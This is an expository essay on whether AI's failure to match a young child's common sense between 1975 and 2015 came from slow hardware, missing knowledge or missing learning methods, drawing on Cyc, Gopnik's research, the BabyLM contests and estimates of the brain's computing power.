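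Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, objects that nobody has done the experiment. He writes that a dog's brain is a network of neurons much like ours, so with thousands of years of training it might learn to play a decent game. He grants that language may depend on brain structures that dogs lack, but points to people who have lost much of their brain and live nearly normal lives. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that a machine might have better mental representations than ours, or might be a copy of a human brain. Walsh's point was about speed alone, but most of these replies also change the program, by giving the dog thousands of years of lessons or a person's brain.

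Yampolskiy gives a better example, the Intel 286, a processor from 1982. It is too slow to recognise speech in real time, but a faster version could do it. The right program exists, and the only problem is that its answers come too late. The slow-moving Stanford Cart had the same problem, but ConceptNet did not, because its answer about sunscreen was wrong rather than late.

A chess program gains in another way, because its programmers wrote it to use whatever time it has. Suppose there are 30 legal moves in each position. Looking *d* moves ahead then means examining about 30<sup>*d*</sup> positions, so a computer a million times as fast can look log(1,000,000) / log(30), or about four, moves further ahead. The same program then plays better chess, so the dog argument fails here. But four moves is a modest gain from a millionfold increase in speed. A method called alpha-beta pruning, which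 skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, can at best double it to eight. Without pruning, looking those extra four moves ahead would require a computer another million times as fast.

Walsh's argument about a faster-thinking dog applies even less to learning programs, as he partly concedes. He says that faster computers let programs learn from more data, and he credits the recent gains of deep learning largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks. His dog has the same brain running at a higher speed, but extra computing power also allows a bigger brain. It also lets researchers run more experiments, so they find out sooner which of their programs are hopeless.

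The comparison to a fast-thinking dog fits only some AI programs from 1975 to 2015. It fits best where people wrote the facts and rules by hand, which was for a long time the main approach to giving programs common sense.

### Common sense typed in by hand

McCarthy's favourite example of a program without common sense was MYCIN, which was written in 1974 to diagnose bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits, he says, it did better than medical students or practising doctors. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, doctors, death or events that happen in time. Its users had to supply the common sense, and running it on a faster computer would not have added the missing concepts. In a lecture, McCarthy (1985) called understanding common sense the key problem facing AI. He had been saying so since 1958, and he admitted that putting this knowledge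 into formal terms had proved very difficult.

In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and a colleague, Mary Shepherd, began Cyc, a project to enter knowledge of the world into a computer by hand. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes the plan as writing this knowledge down as statements of logic and having a computer combine them to reach conclusions.

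Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains why he thought people had to enter Cyc's first million facts by hand. If the police arrest demonstrators because "they feared violence", "they" means the police. If the reason is that "they advocated violence", it means the demonstrators. A program needs some knowledge of police and demonstrators to understand either sentence, so it can't get that knowledge by reading. Learning from experience also depends on prior knowledge, since one learns things close to what one already knows. Lenat hoped that from the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to gather the rest through reading and learning.

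The facts were ones that encyclopedias leave out because everybody knows them. Lenat's examples include that people do not eat while asleep, and that a person's nose is normally visible but her heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even these facts have exceptions, such as when a surgeon sees a patient's heart, so Cyc stored each one as true by default within a certain context. At first the team also gave each fact a numerical degree of certainty, but they dropped this when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

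By 1995 Lenat's team had spent 100 person-years entering about a million facts into Cyc, or 10,000 facts per person per year, about forty each working day. Liu's history of the project, *Cyc*, gives totals after forty years of 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 rules per person per year. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but they suggest that the pace rose by only about half while computers became many thousands of times faster. Faster machines could not make people think of facts any faster, though they would have helped Cyc somewhat, because the team had given up on drawing every conclusion that followed from the facts, partly to save computing time.

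In 1995 Lenat wrote that he had very high hopes for learning and language in the next ten years. McCarthy described Cyc in 2007 as a "large but spotty" collection. Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the company Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, so that a doctor could type a request in plain English and get a list with the reasoning behind it. But *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai 2025) quotes a passage of Liu's history saying that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. The project had cost $200 million. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, though he also complains of the company's secrecy, which leaves outsiders with little to judge by.

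This result is evidence against the view that common sense was mainly a matter of collecting enough facts. Lenat had thought that a million facts would start the program learning by itself, but thirty million did not. Knowledge could still be important, and Wolfram agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world, and asks how to encode and use it. Language models later got theirs from text that people had already written, using massive computation. Lenat had rejected automatic learning in the early 1980s because he thought the existing methods would never scale up, and with the computers he had, he was probably right. Programs therefore lacked knowledge partly because computers were not yet powerful enough to collect it.

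### Ideas that waited for hardware

Neural networks are the clearest case of an idea that came before the machines it needed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can also lose because it doesn't suit them.

Training a neural network relies on backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Hooker dates its invention to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, date from 1982, and researchers combined them with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the parts existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

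Hooker attributes much of the delay to the type of processor. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which breaks down into many simple sums that can run at the same time. An ordinary processor works through its instructions one after another and fetches its data through a single narrow channel, so it spends much of its time waiting. Graphics processors, which chip makers had developed for video games and films, are good at this kind of sum. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. They could then train networks with more layers, and results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, improved sharply in 2011, 2012 and 2015.

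In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. The difference came from matching the program to the chip, and is too large to be explained by one year of Moore's law. Counting operations per second therefore measures only part of what neural networks had lacked.

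The available tools also affected which ideas people had. Hooker writes that until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master Lisp or Prolog, programming languages that suit logic but are clumsy for neural networks. Most of the special-purpose computers of the 1980s also suited logic better. The field's lack of ideas is therefore hard to separate from its machines and languages, which made logic-based ideas much easier to try than neural networks.

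McCarthy's doubt about a billionfold increase was justified in 1976, when the field's ideas were not enough. That year he called one of Moravec's arguments for neural networks, that animals have them, fallacious. He replied that engineers can reach designs that evolution cannot, though he added that he might have misunderstood the point. By Hooker's dates, backpropagation, an essential part of the later success, already existed, but hardly anyone in AI was using it. Convolutional networks came later, and so did the data, since nobody in the 1970s had a collection of labelled photographs like ImageNet. The case that the programs were missing is much weaker for 1989, because by then a good part of what was missing was hardware and data.

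Hooker cites the principle that success requires several things at once, and that lacking any one of them is enough to fail. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837, but it stayed on paper partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Hooker also limits what she concludes from the history, because nobody can rerun it to see which forgotten ideas would have succeeded on other hardware. Researchers can test some old methods on new machines, but not methods that nobody developed for lack of a suitable machine. Hardware may be holding back some methods now. Capsule networks, a newer design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors.

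### How small a computer might be enough

Few people now share McCarthy's faith in the computers of the 1970s, though the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comes close. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a mind equal to a person's, at human speed, on a 286. He would not be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

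Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, knows of no written argument for this. Someone had objected that following a video feed takes at least a few operations for every point of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can do. Byrnes adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold what a person knows about the world. Both objections apply more strongly to the PDP-10. By Moravec's figures, the eye delivers ten million points a second, and the PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second, too few to process each point even once. That may be why McCarthy wrote only "perhaps" about vision. The PDP-10 could also address only about 262,000 memory locations, roughly a quarter of the number of facts in Cyc in 1995, so it would have had to fetch most of those facts from much slower storage.

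Byrnes makes a more moderate claim. He thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that one expensive gaming computer of January 2023 would be enough to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had the right algorithm and a few years to refine it. He stood by this in 2024. He bases his estimate on the brain, but argues that a program that uses the brain's methods needs far less computing power than one that imitates every neuron. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 million clock cycles per second. Imitating it perfectly took a computer running at 3 billion cycles per second, but imitations that got the games right without matching every detail had worked in the 1990s on computers running at 25 million.

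This is McCarthy's argument, but it assumes a much more powerful computer. Byrnes's graphics card performs about 83 trillion FLOP/s, half a million times the peak of the Cray-1 of 1976. Tianhe-2, the fastest machine of 2015, was more than 600 times as fast as the card. If the card provides roughly the minimum computing power needed, AI lacked both the program and the machine in 1976, but by 2015 at least one laboratory had more than enough computing power and lacked only the program. Sutton's goal of a 20-watt system is a related bet, since it would need a far more efficient method than today's.

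Several readers thought Byrnes's figure too low. In the discussion of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one pointed out that the card reaches its top speed only on dense tables of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse, and calculated that reading a brain-sized network from memory fast enough would take about a hundred such cards. Another, an engineer who works on AI chips, arrived at 960 data-centre processors and perhaps $50 million. Byrnes told the engineer that a good program need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. He told the first reader that he doubted the brain's huge number of connections was there to save computation, because GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seemed to need fewer operations than the brain's language areas for a similar amount of thinking. If his estimate is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers may miss some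 principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and make up for it with more hardware.

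## The case that a child's advantage lies in how it learns

A three-year-old learns facts about penguins and sunscreen from very little experience, without anyone having to program them in. Some psychologists and computer scientists think AI in 2015 lacked a machine that could learn this way.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a machine of this kind before AI had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how a computer might answer typed questions so well that people would take it for a person. He thought speed was probably no obstacle, since parts of the machines of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw the difficulty in writing the program, which he guessed would take up no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and at that rate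 sixty people could finish in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. Those 3,000 person-years are somewhat more than went into Cyc.

Turing wanted a quicker way, so he suggested writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that the program could be short. He expected educating it to take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not expect the first attempt to be any good, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it.

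Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone teach very slowly, because each one carries so little information. A child who had to guess the words of a poem, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore needs a language in which to give the pupil facts and orders. Turing worried less about whether the machine had eyes and legs, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown him that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

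Turing built a simple child machine and taught it a few things, though he did not count this as a real success. Later researchers built robots that start with some built-in abilities and learn by handling objects and interacting with people. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, favour this approach but concede that such projects had not yet fully reached the speech of a two-year-old. After seventy years, that is a poor record for Turing's plan in its literal form. It does not show whether the fault lay in how researchers taught their programs or in the programs themselves.

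### Gopnik's argument

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how young children learn. *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?* (Gopnik, 2015) begins with statistical learning, which means finding patterns in data. Babies are very good at this, and deep learning had recently made computers good at it too, so that they could label photographs from the internet. But a baby needs only a few examples to recognise a cat, while the programs needed huge numbers of pictures, even though people had already chosen to photograph the cat, framed it neatly and labelled it.

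Gopnik next argues that any learner can learn only a limited amount from patterns. The astronomer Tycho Brahe collected a vast number of observations and could use them to predict the positions of stars. Johannes Kepler found a theory that explained such observations, and used it to make predictions that Brahe could never have made. Gopnik thinks preschool children learn as Kepler did, by forming hypotheses about the world and testing them. By 2015, computers could test hypotheses very well using Bayesian methods, which calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence.

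For Gopnik, the really hard problem is deciding which hypotheses to test, because there are infinitely many. Small children make strange guesses, but they are good at making the right sort of strange guess, and can be better at it than adults. Gopnik wrote that researchers had almost no idea how children do this, and she expected that even the largest computers would be no match for very young children until researchers found out.

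She describes one of her laboratory's experiments in Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, an extract from a 2019 book chapter. The researchers gave children a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. They showed, for example, that two red blocks made it work, while a green one and a yellow one did not. From one or two such examples, eighteen-month-olds worked out that the two objects had to be the same, and then chose two objects of the same shape. The examples fit other rules equally well, such as "red things work", so the children seem to have started with some idea of which rules were worth trying.

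In the same chapter, Gopnik stresses that children learn actively and socially. Their play is more systematic than it looks, and they tend to try things that produce useful evidence. They also learn from what other people say and judge how far to trust each speaker.

If that kind of experience matters, faster hardware helps less than expected. A game-playing program can produce its own experience, and a faster computer lets it play more games in an hour. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go, played hundreds of millions of games against itself. But a robot learning from objects and people has to wait for them, because a block falls at the same speed whatever processor the robot has, and a parent takes just as long to answer. Many robots working at once could gather experience faster, and so could a good simulation of the world, though the simulation would need a lot of computing power.

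Like McCarthy, Gopnik thinks that computation is the only scientific explanation of how a brain can be intelligent, so she says that an algorithm is missing. Unlike Lenat, who wanted people to write down what a child knows about the world, she wants to understand how the child learned it.

### Brooks's four goals and Moravec's paradox

Brooks has turned the abilities of children into targets for AI. The essay by Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, sets four goals:

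| Goal | Examples of what the child can do |
|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | Recognise an oddly shaped chair as a chair, and see that a rock will do as a seat |
| Language understanding of a four-year-old | Take turns in a conversation among several people, and follow half-finished sentences and unfamiliar accents |
| Manual dexterity of a six-year-old | Tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, and pick up a cat safely |
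| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Realise that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look in the old place |

During a public talk, Brooks held up one of his keys and asked a two-year-old from the audience what it was. She had never seen that key before, but she answered "a key" with some scorn. He adds that a child who has seen one drawing or stuffed toy of a giraffe will then recognise giraffes in any form.

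Brooks chose these goals because he thinks no machine will seem as intelligent as a person without them, and because robots that look after people will need them. He set no tests because, in his experience, researchers put their effort into beating them, and rather stupid chatbots have won contests based on Turing's typed conversation. He would rather let people who know both children and the machine well judge the machine's general competence. ConceptNet's average score supports his suspicion of tests, since it did not mean that the system had a four-year-old's common sense. But two well-informed people may disagree, and Brooks offers no way to settle the matter.

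In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed testing a child-like robot by having it act out hundreds or even thousands of short, specific scenes. In one, the robot builds a ladder to reach a box on a high shelf, finds that the rungs are loose, refuses to climb and explains why. Using so many varied scenes would make it much harder to program the robot's responses one by one.

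Most of Brooks's goals are things that adults hardly think of as skills. Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He explained this reversal, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that sight and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning had begun to develop only recently. People use the older skills without effort because they are so highly developed, and so wrongly assume that they are simple. Most models of late 2025 still scored below three-year-olds on a set of visual puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

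The paradox fits all three explanations of the gap between machines and children. Moravec took it as a sign of how much computing goes into seeing. McCarthy could have replied that nobody had found the right programs for seeing, and Gopnik concludes that a baby's ordinary learning is harder to imitate than an expert's reasoning. The contrast is also a little unfair to the adult experts. Brooks points out that when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, engineers typed in Lee's moves and placed the program's stones on the board. The program did only the part of the game that suits a computer, while Lee also had to see the board and handle the stones.

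### How much a child hears and sees

Later language models made it possible to quantify Gopnik's claim that machines need far more data. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank compares the models' training text with the speech that children hear. He estimates that a child hears about 100,000 to a million words a month. For an adult who reads a lot, he adds the words in two or three books a week over ten to fifteen years.

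| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a great deal | 60 million |
| Well-read 20-year-old | up to 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 | 1 trillion |

The models' figures are in tokens, which include punctuation marks and parts of words, but this makes little difference to gaps this large. Chinchilla was trained on about 17,000 times as much language as the five-year-old who hears a great deal, and about 170,000 times as much as the one who hears little. Yet even that child can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank writes that a model trained on a human amount of text would at best produce incoherent text and could not learn a new task from examples.

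The comparison is rough because the models used some of the trillion tokens to learn things that no five-year-old knows, such as chemistry, law and computer code. Frank adds that researchers usually test models on complex problems and children on simple ones with plenty of help, so part of the apparent gap may come from differences between the tests.

Children also take in a great deal besides words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has often made this point by estimating how much a four-year-old has seen. Moravec's figures can be used for a similar estimate. If the eye delivers ten million points a second and a child is awake for eleven hours a day, she takes in roughly 600 trillion points over four years, or about 16,000 waking hours. That is about 400 points for every token in Chinchilla's training text. Counted this way, the child has had more data than the model, and her efficiency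 looks much less mysterious.

Most of what a child sees adds almost no new information, because one moment's view of a kitchen is almost the same as the next. Blind children also learn to talk, and Helen Keller learned language through touch, so a large amount of visual data may help with learning language but cannot be essential.

### Models on a child's ration of words

A direct way to test the importance of data is to train a model on no more words than a child hears. BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, has entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. By Frank's figures, a child who hears a great deal of speech reaches 100 million words at about eight, while a three-year-old has heard between 4 and 36 million. The smaller version is therefore the closer match to a three-year-old.

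*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. The standard training text of 100 million words included about 29 million from recorded talk with young children, along with children's stories, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. This is closer to a child's experience than the text used in the first contest, only 39 per cent of which was of a kind a child might plausibly meet, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). The models could still go through their text ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences only once.

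The models learned grammar surprisingly well. One test presents pairs of sentences like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Some of the small models did about as well as a version of Llama, a language model made by Meta, with 70 billion adjustable numbers. But the small models did worse than both Llama and people on tests of language understanding. On a test of everyday knowledge, they scored about 50 to 55 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Other researchers tested whether such models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant, and found that they did much worse than children.

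So even a program with no body and no parents can learn most of the grammar from as many words as a child hears. This counts against the idea that grammar needs a special kind of learning. But the models were weak at common sense, as ConceptNet was in 2015, and children still have an advantage there.

The contest also tested some ideas about how children learn. Many entrants gave their models easy text first and harder text later, but the most effective entries changed the design of the network or the way it was trained. In a new track, small models could learn from a larger model's feedback. The winning team had its small model write story endings, which the larger model scored for coherence, readability and creativity, much like the rewards Turing had in mind. This worked less well than training on text alone. Adding pictures did not help either, though the organisers think the ready-made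 image data they supplied may be part of the reason. These results do not rule out the importance of a real parent, because a program that scores stories is a very limited substitute for one.

In the two text-only tracks, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between the number of operations a team used in training and its model's score. With a small, fixed amount of text, better methods mattered more than computing power. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (February 2026) announced a fourth contest, which adds Dutch and Chinese.

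### Learning through a child's eyes

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues built a model that learned from what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera on the child's head, which is less than six days of waking life. They trained the model to give similar codes to a picture and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to mismatched pairs. It learned to link some words to the right objects, such as balls. This suggests that a learner can pick up some first words by simple association, without acting on its surroundings or knowing any language beforehand.

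Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) say in *EgoBabyVLM* that it is still unclear how robust such learning is. In their study, in which Frank took part, they trained models on 863 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 31 children aged between six and thirty months. They trained the same kinds of model on videos of adults going about their lives, on instructional videos, and on photographs with written captions. The four collections contained roughly similar numbers of pictures and sentences. The researchers then gave each model about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using only words from its training.

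The models trained on captioned photographs performed nearly as well as a well-known model trained on pictures from across the web, while those trained on the children's videos scored near chance. Lin and colleagues attributed this to how loosely the speech matched the pictures. Parents often talk about things the child isn't looking at. To measure the match, they had an existing model rate how well each sentence fitted its picture, then shuffled the sentences and repeated the ratings. A score of 0 means that the real pairs fit no better than the shuffled ones, and 1 is the highest score. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the children's videos 0.01.

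This is the best evidence in the section for Gopnik's view, because two standard learning methods failed on the kind of experience from which children learn. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a two-year-old has been awake for about 8,000 hours, nine times the total length of the video, and her hours form one continuous life, while the video contains pieces of 31 lives. The camera also leaves out much of what she uses to work out what a word means. She can follow her mother's eyes, point at the dog, or pick up the cup and see what her mother says. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues made such actions central to a 2025 theory of how children learn language, as Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* reports. A model trained on the videos can learn only from the recorded results of a child's choices,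 without making any of its own.

A better algorithm might learn more from the same videos. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish report from 2026, mentions that Frank's group has tried a new kind of model on children's head-camera footage and found it better at learning how objects move and what causes what. If this work succeeds, it will show that AI needed a better way of learning rather than a body.

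### Evolution may have done the training

Counting a child's words from birth leaves out everything that happened before birth. In Frank's account, evolution may have given babies some knowledge of objects, people and events, or a brain whose structure makes them learn such things quickly. In a passage that Sloman quotes, McCarthy likewise suggests that children and dogs are born expecting objects to go on existing when out of sight. Brooks argues that a red ball looks red in both sunlight and shade because evolution built in a correction for the light. He thinks engineers would progress faster by building in such abilities than by making a program learn everything.

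Built-in knowledge can replace a great deal of data. Gopnik describes a program by Brenden Lake and colleagues that recognises unfamiliar handwritten characters. The researchers gave it a general model of how people draw, one stroke after another, and it worked out which strokes had probably produced each character. It did much better than a deep-learning program given the same data, and about as well as people. But the program needed people to supply this model, which is useful only for characters.

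The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have supplied. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 750 million bytes. The 175 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-3 take up several hundred times as much. Genes cannot specify the strength of every connection in a brain, and they do not contain words such as "giraffe". They can pass on a general layout, some expectations about the world and a good way of learning.

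This reply explains why children learn so quickly, but engineers still have to find out what evolution built. They could do this by understanding it, as McCarthy hoped, or by a vast search of their own, which would need the computing power Moravec asked for. The reply also undermines Turing's hope that a child's mind has so little mechanism that someone could program it easily.

### Learning once and copying

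A trained model can be copied in minutes, while every child has to learn from the beginning. If 17,000 copies of Chinchilla are in use, its trillion training tokens come to about 60 million per copy, the same as for a five-year-old who hears a great deal of language. For anyone who wants a useful machine, spreading the data over many copies is a strong answer to the complaint that it is wasted. Stefik and Price mention a related proposal for robots to pool what they learn.

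Copying does much less to explain the gap in 2015, because no machine then had a three-year-old's abilities for other machines to copy. Copying a model also reproduces its mistakes and gaps along with its knowledge. It works best for things that people have recorded in bulk, such as written language, and far fewer recordings exist of what fingers feel while tying a shoelace.

### Few examples, after a great many

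Gopnik's contrast between machines that need thousands of examples and children who need a few has also weakened since 2015. A large language model can often do a new task after seeing two or three examples in the user's request, without being retrained. This ability is called in-context learning. So a system that began by finding statistical patterns can come to learn from a few examples, which Gopnik's essay gave little reason to expect.

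But the ability appears only after a lot of training. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words did not have it reliably. They cite earlier work on the parts of a network that find an earlier use of the current word and predict that the same thing will follow it again. Those parts develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 40 times what the five-year-old who hears a great deal has heard. Frank compares this with children, who can reason flexibly about new tasks from an early age.

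A model's long training can be compared to evolution, and the user's request to childhood. On this view, machines and people both learn quickly only after a long preparation, and the word counts compare a child's short second stage with a model's long first one. This makes the gap less puzzling, but it also means that computing power matters again, since a laboratory in 2015 would have needed enough of it to complete the preparation. The analogy fails when it comes to keeping what was learned. The two-year-old who has seen one picture of a giraffe still knows what a giraffe is the next day, but in-context learning leaves the model's adjustable numbers unchanged, so a later conversation starts without the lesson unless someone has saved it or trained the model again.

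## How much computing a child's brain does, and whether the machines were below it

A laboratory in 2015 could have given a machine that kind of preparation only if it had enough computing power, and the only working example from which to estimate the amount is a brain. If every computer of the period was far weaker than a child's brain, little can be learned from AI's failures about whether researchers had the right ideas. Something besides speed must have been missing, however, if some computers were as powerful as a brain.

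Researchers have estimated how much computing the brain does in three main ways: scaling up from an estimate for the retina, counting the signals that pass between neurons, and comparing part of the brain with a program that does a similar job. This section gives the estimates in powers of ten, where 10<sup>12</sup> is a trillion and 10<sup>15</sup> is a thousand trillion. Older estimates count computer instructions and newer ones count floating-point operations (FLOP), but that difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

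### Moravec's revisions

In the 1970s, Moravec estimated that the brain's computing power equalled that of a million PDP-10s, or about 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. In the mid-1980s he made a new estimate, starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye.

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated that doing the retina's job takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He kept his earlier figures of a million fibres in the optic nerve and ten images a second, with each fibre reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. That makes ten million detections a second, and a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each.

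Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up an estimate for the retina. In the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10<sup>13</sup> instructions per second. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

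| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| End of the 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | In about twenty years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10<sup>14</sup> | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but his predicted dates moved mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine. The price he assumed for the machine fell by a factor of more than a million.

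In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec also predicted that the largest machines would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second by about 2010. By his account, several supercomputers had already passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it for about six million dollars by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. Human-level AI did not follow, though by then he had raised his estimate of the computing power it required tenfold, and none of these machines was available for robotics.

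One of Moravec's two checks on his figure of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS (million instructions per second), about the ratio computers have had throughout their history. But Moravec himself explains the ratio in computers by how long human users are willing to wait, so the match may be a coincidence.

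The other check was chess. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rates Deep Blue's special chips at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain. He finds it plausible that Kasparov can apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

### Sandberg's objections

Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's 1998 paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina is a good sample of the brain. Evolution has highly optimised the retina, its structure is repetitive, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and may do significantly more computing.

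Sandberg also thought Moravec should have stayed with neuron counts. The retina has about 10<sup>8</sup> neurons and the brain 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>, so the multiplier is only 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be too small, but his multiplier gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup>, which would make it 10 to 100 times too large.

Sandberg's other estimate was higher. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into roughly 10<sup>8</sup> columns of about 100 each. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> links. At 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> instructions a second. So one critic, using two methods that both look reasonable, got figures at least a thousand times apart.

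Moravec granted that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if anyone had a convincing program to compare it with. He defended using volume as the measure because two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize computing per cubic millimetre rather than per cell. He thought the error could go either way because the retina must be thin and transparent. That constraint may have led to denser computing than in other tissue, or it may have ruled out better designs. He rejected Sandberg's count of signals because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

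### Counting the signals

The most thorough later attempt, Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), does count signals. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, considered several methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might match people.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's fibre to its synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying these figures, he finds that spikes reach synapses 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> times a second. He allows 1 FLOP for the effect of each arrival in a simple model,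 and up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

He also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, this again gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The upper figure covers a more detailed electrical model of the neuron than he thinks many specialists would consider necessary.

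Sandberg's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> signals a second is 10 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's, and the difference comes from the assumed firing rate alone. Sandberg assumed 100 signals a second on every link, while Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires at most about once a second on average.

Learning is one of the larger uncertainties. Synapses change with experience, and simulating those changes takes computing too, but many of the processes are slow, so Carlsmith expects his estimate to cover them. He expects the same of the brain's other kinds of signal, which are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Some evidence suggests a much higher figure. One group trained an artificial network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and a brain made of such networks might need about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Other evidence suggests a lower figure, since neurons are noisy and many may duplicate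 one another's work. Carlsmith finds the case for lower figures stronger.

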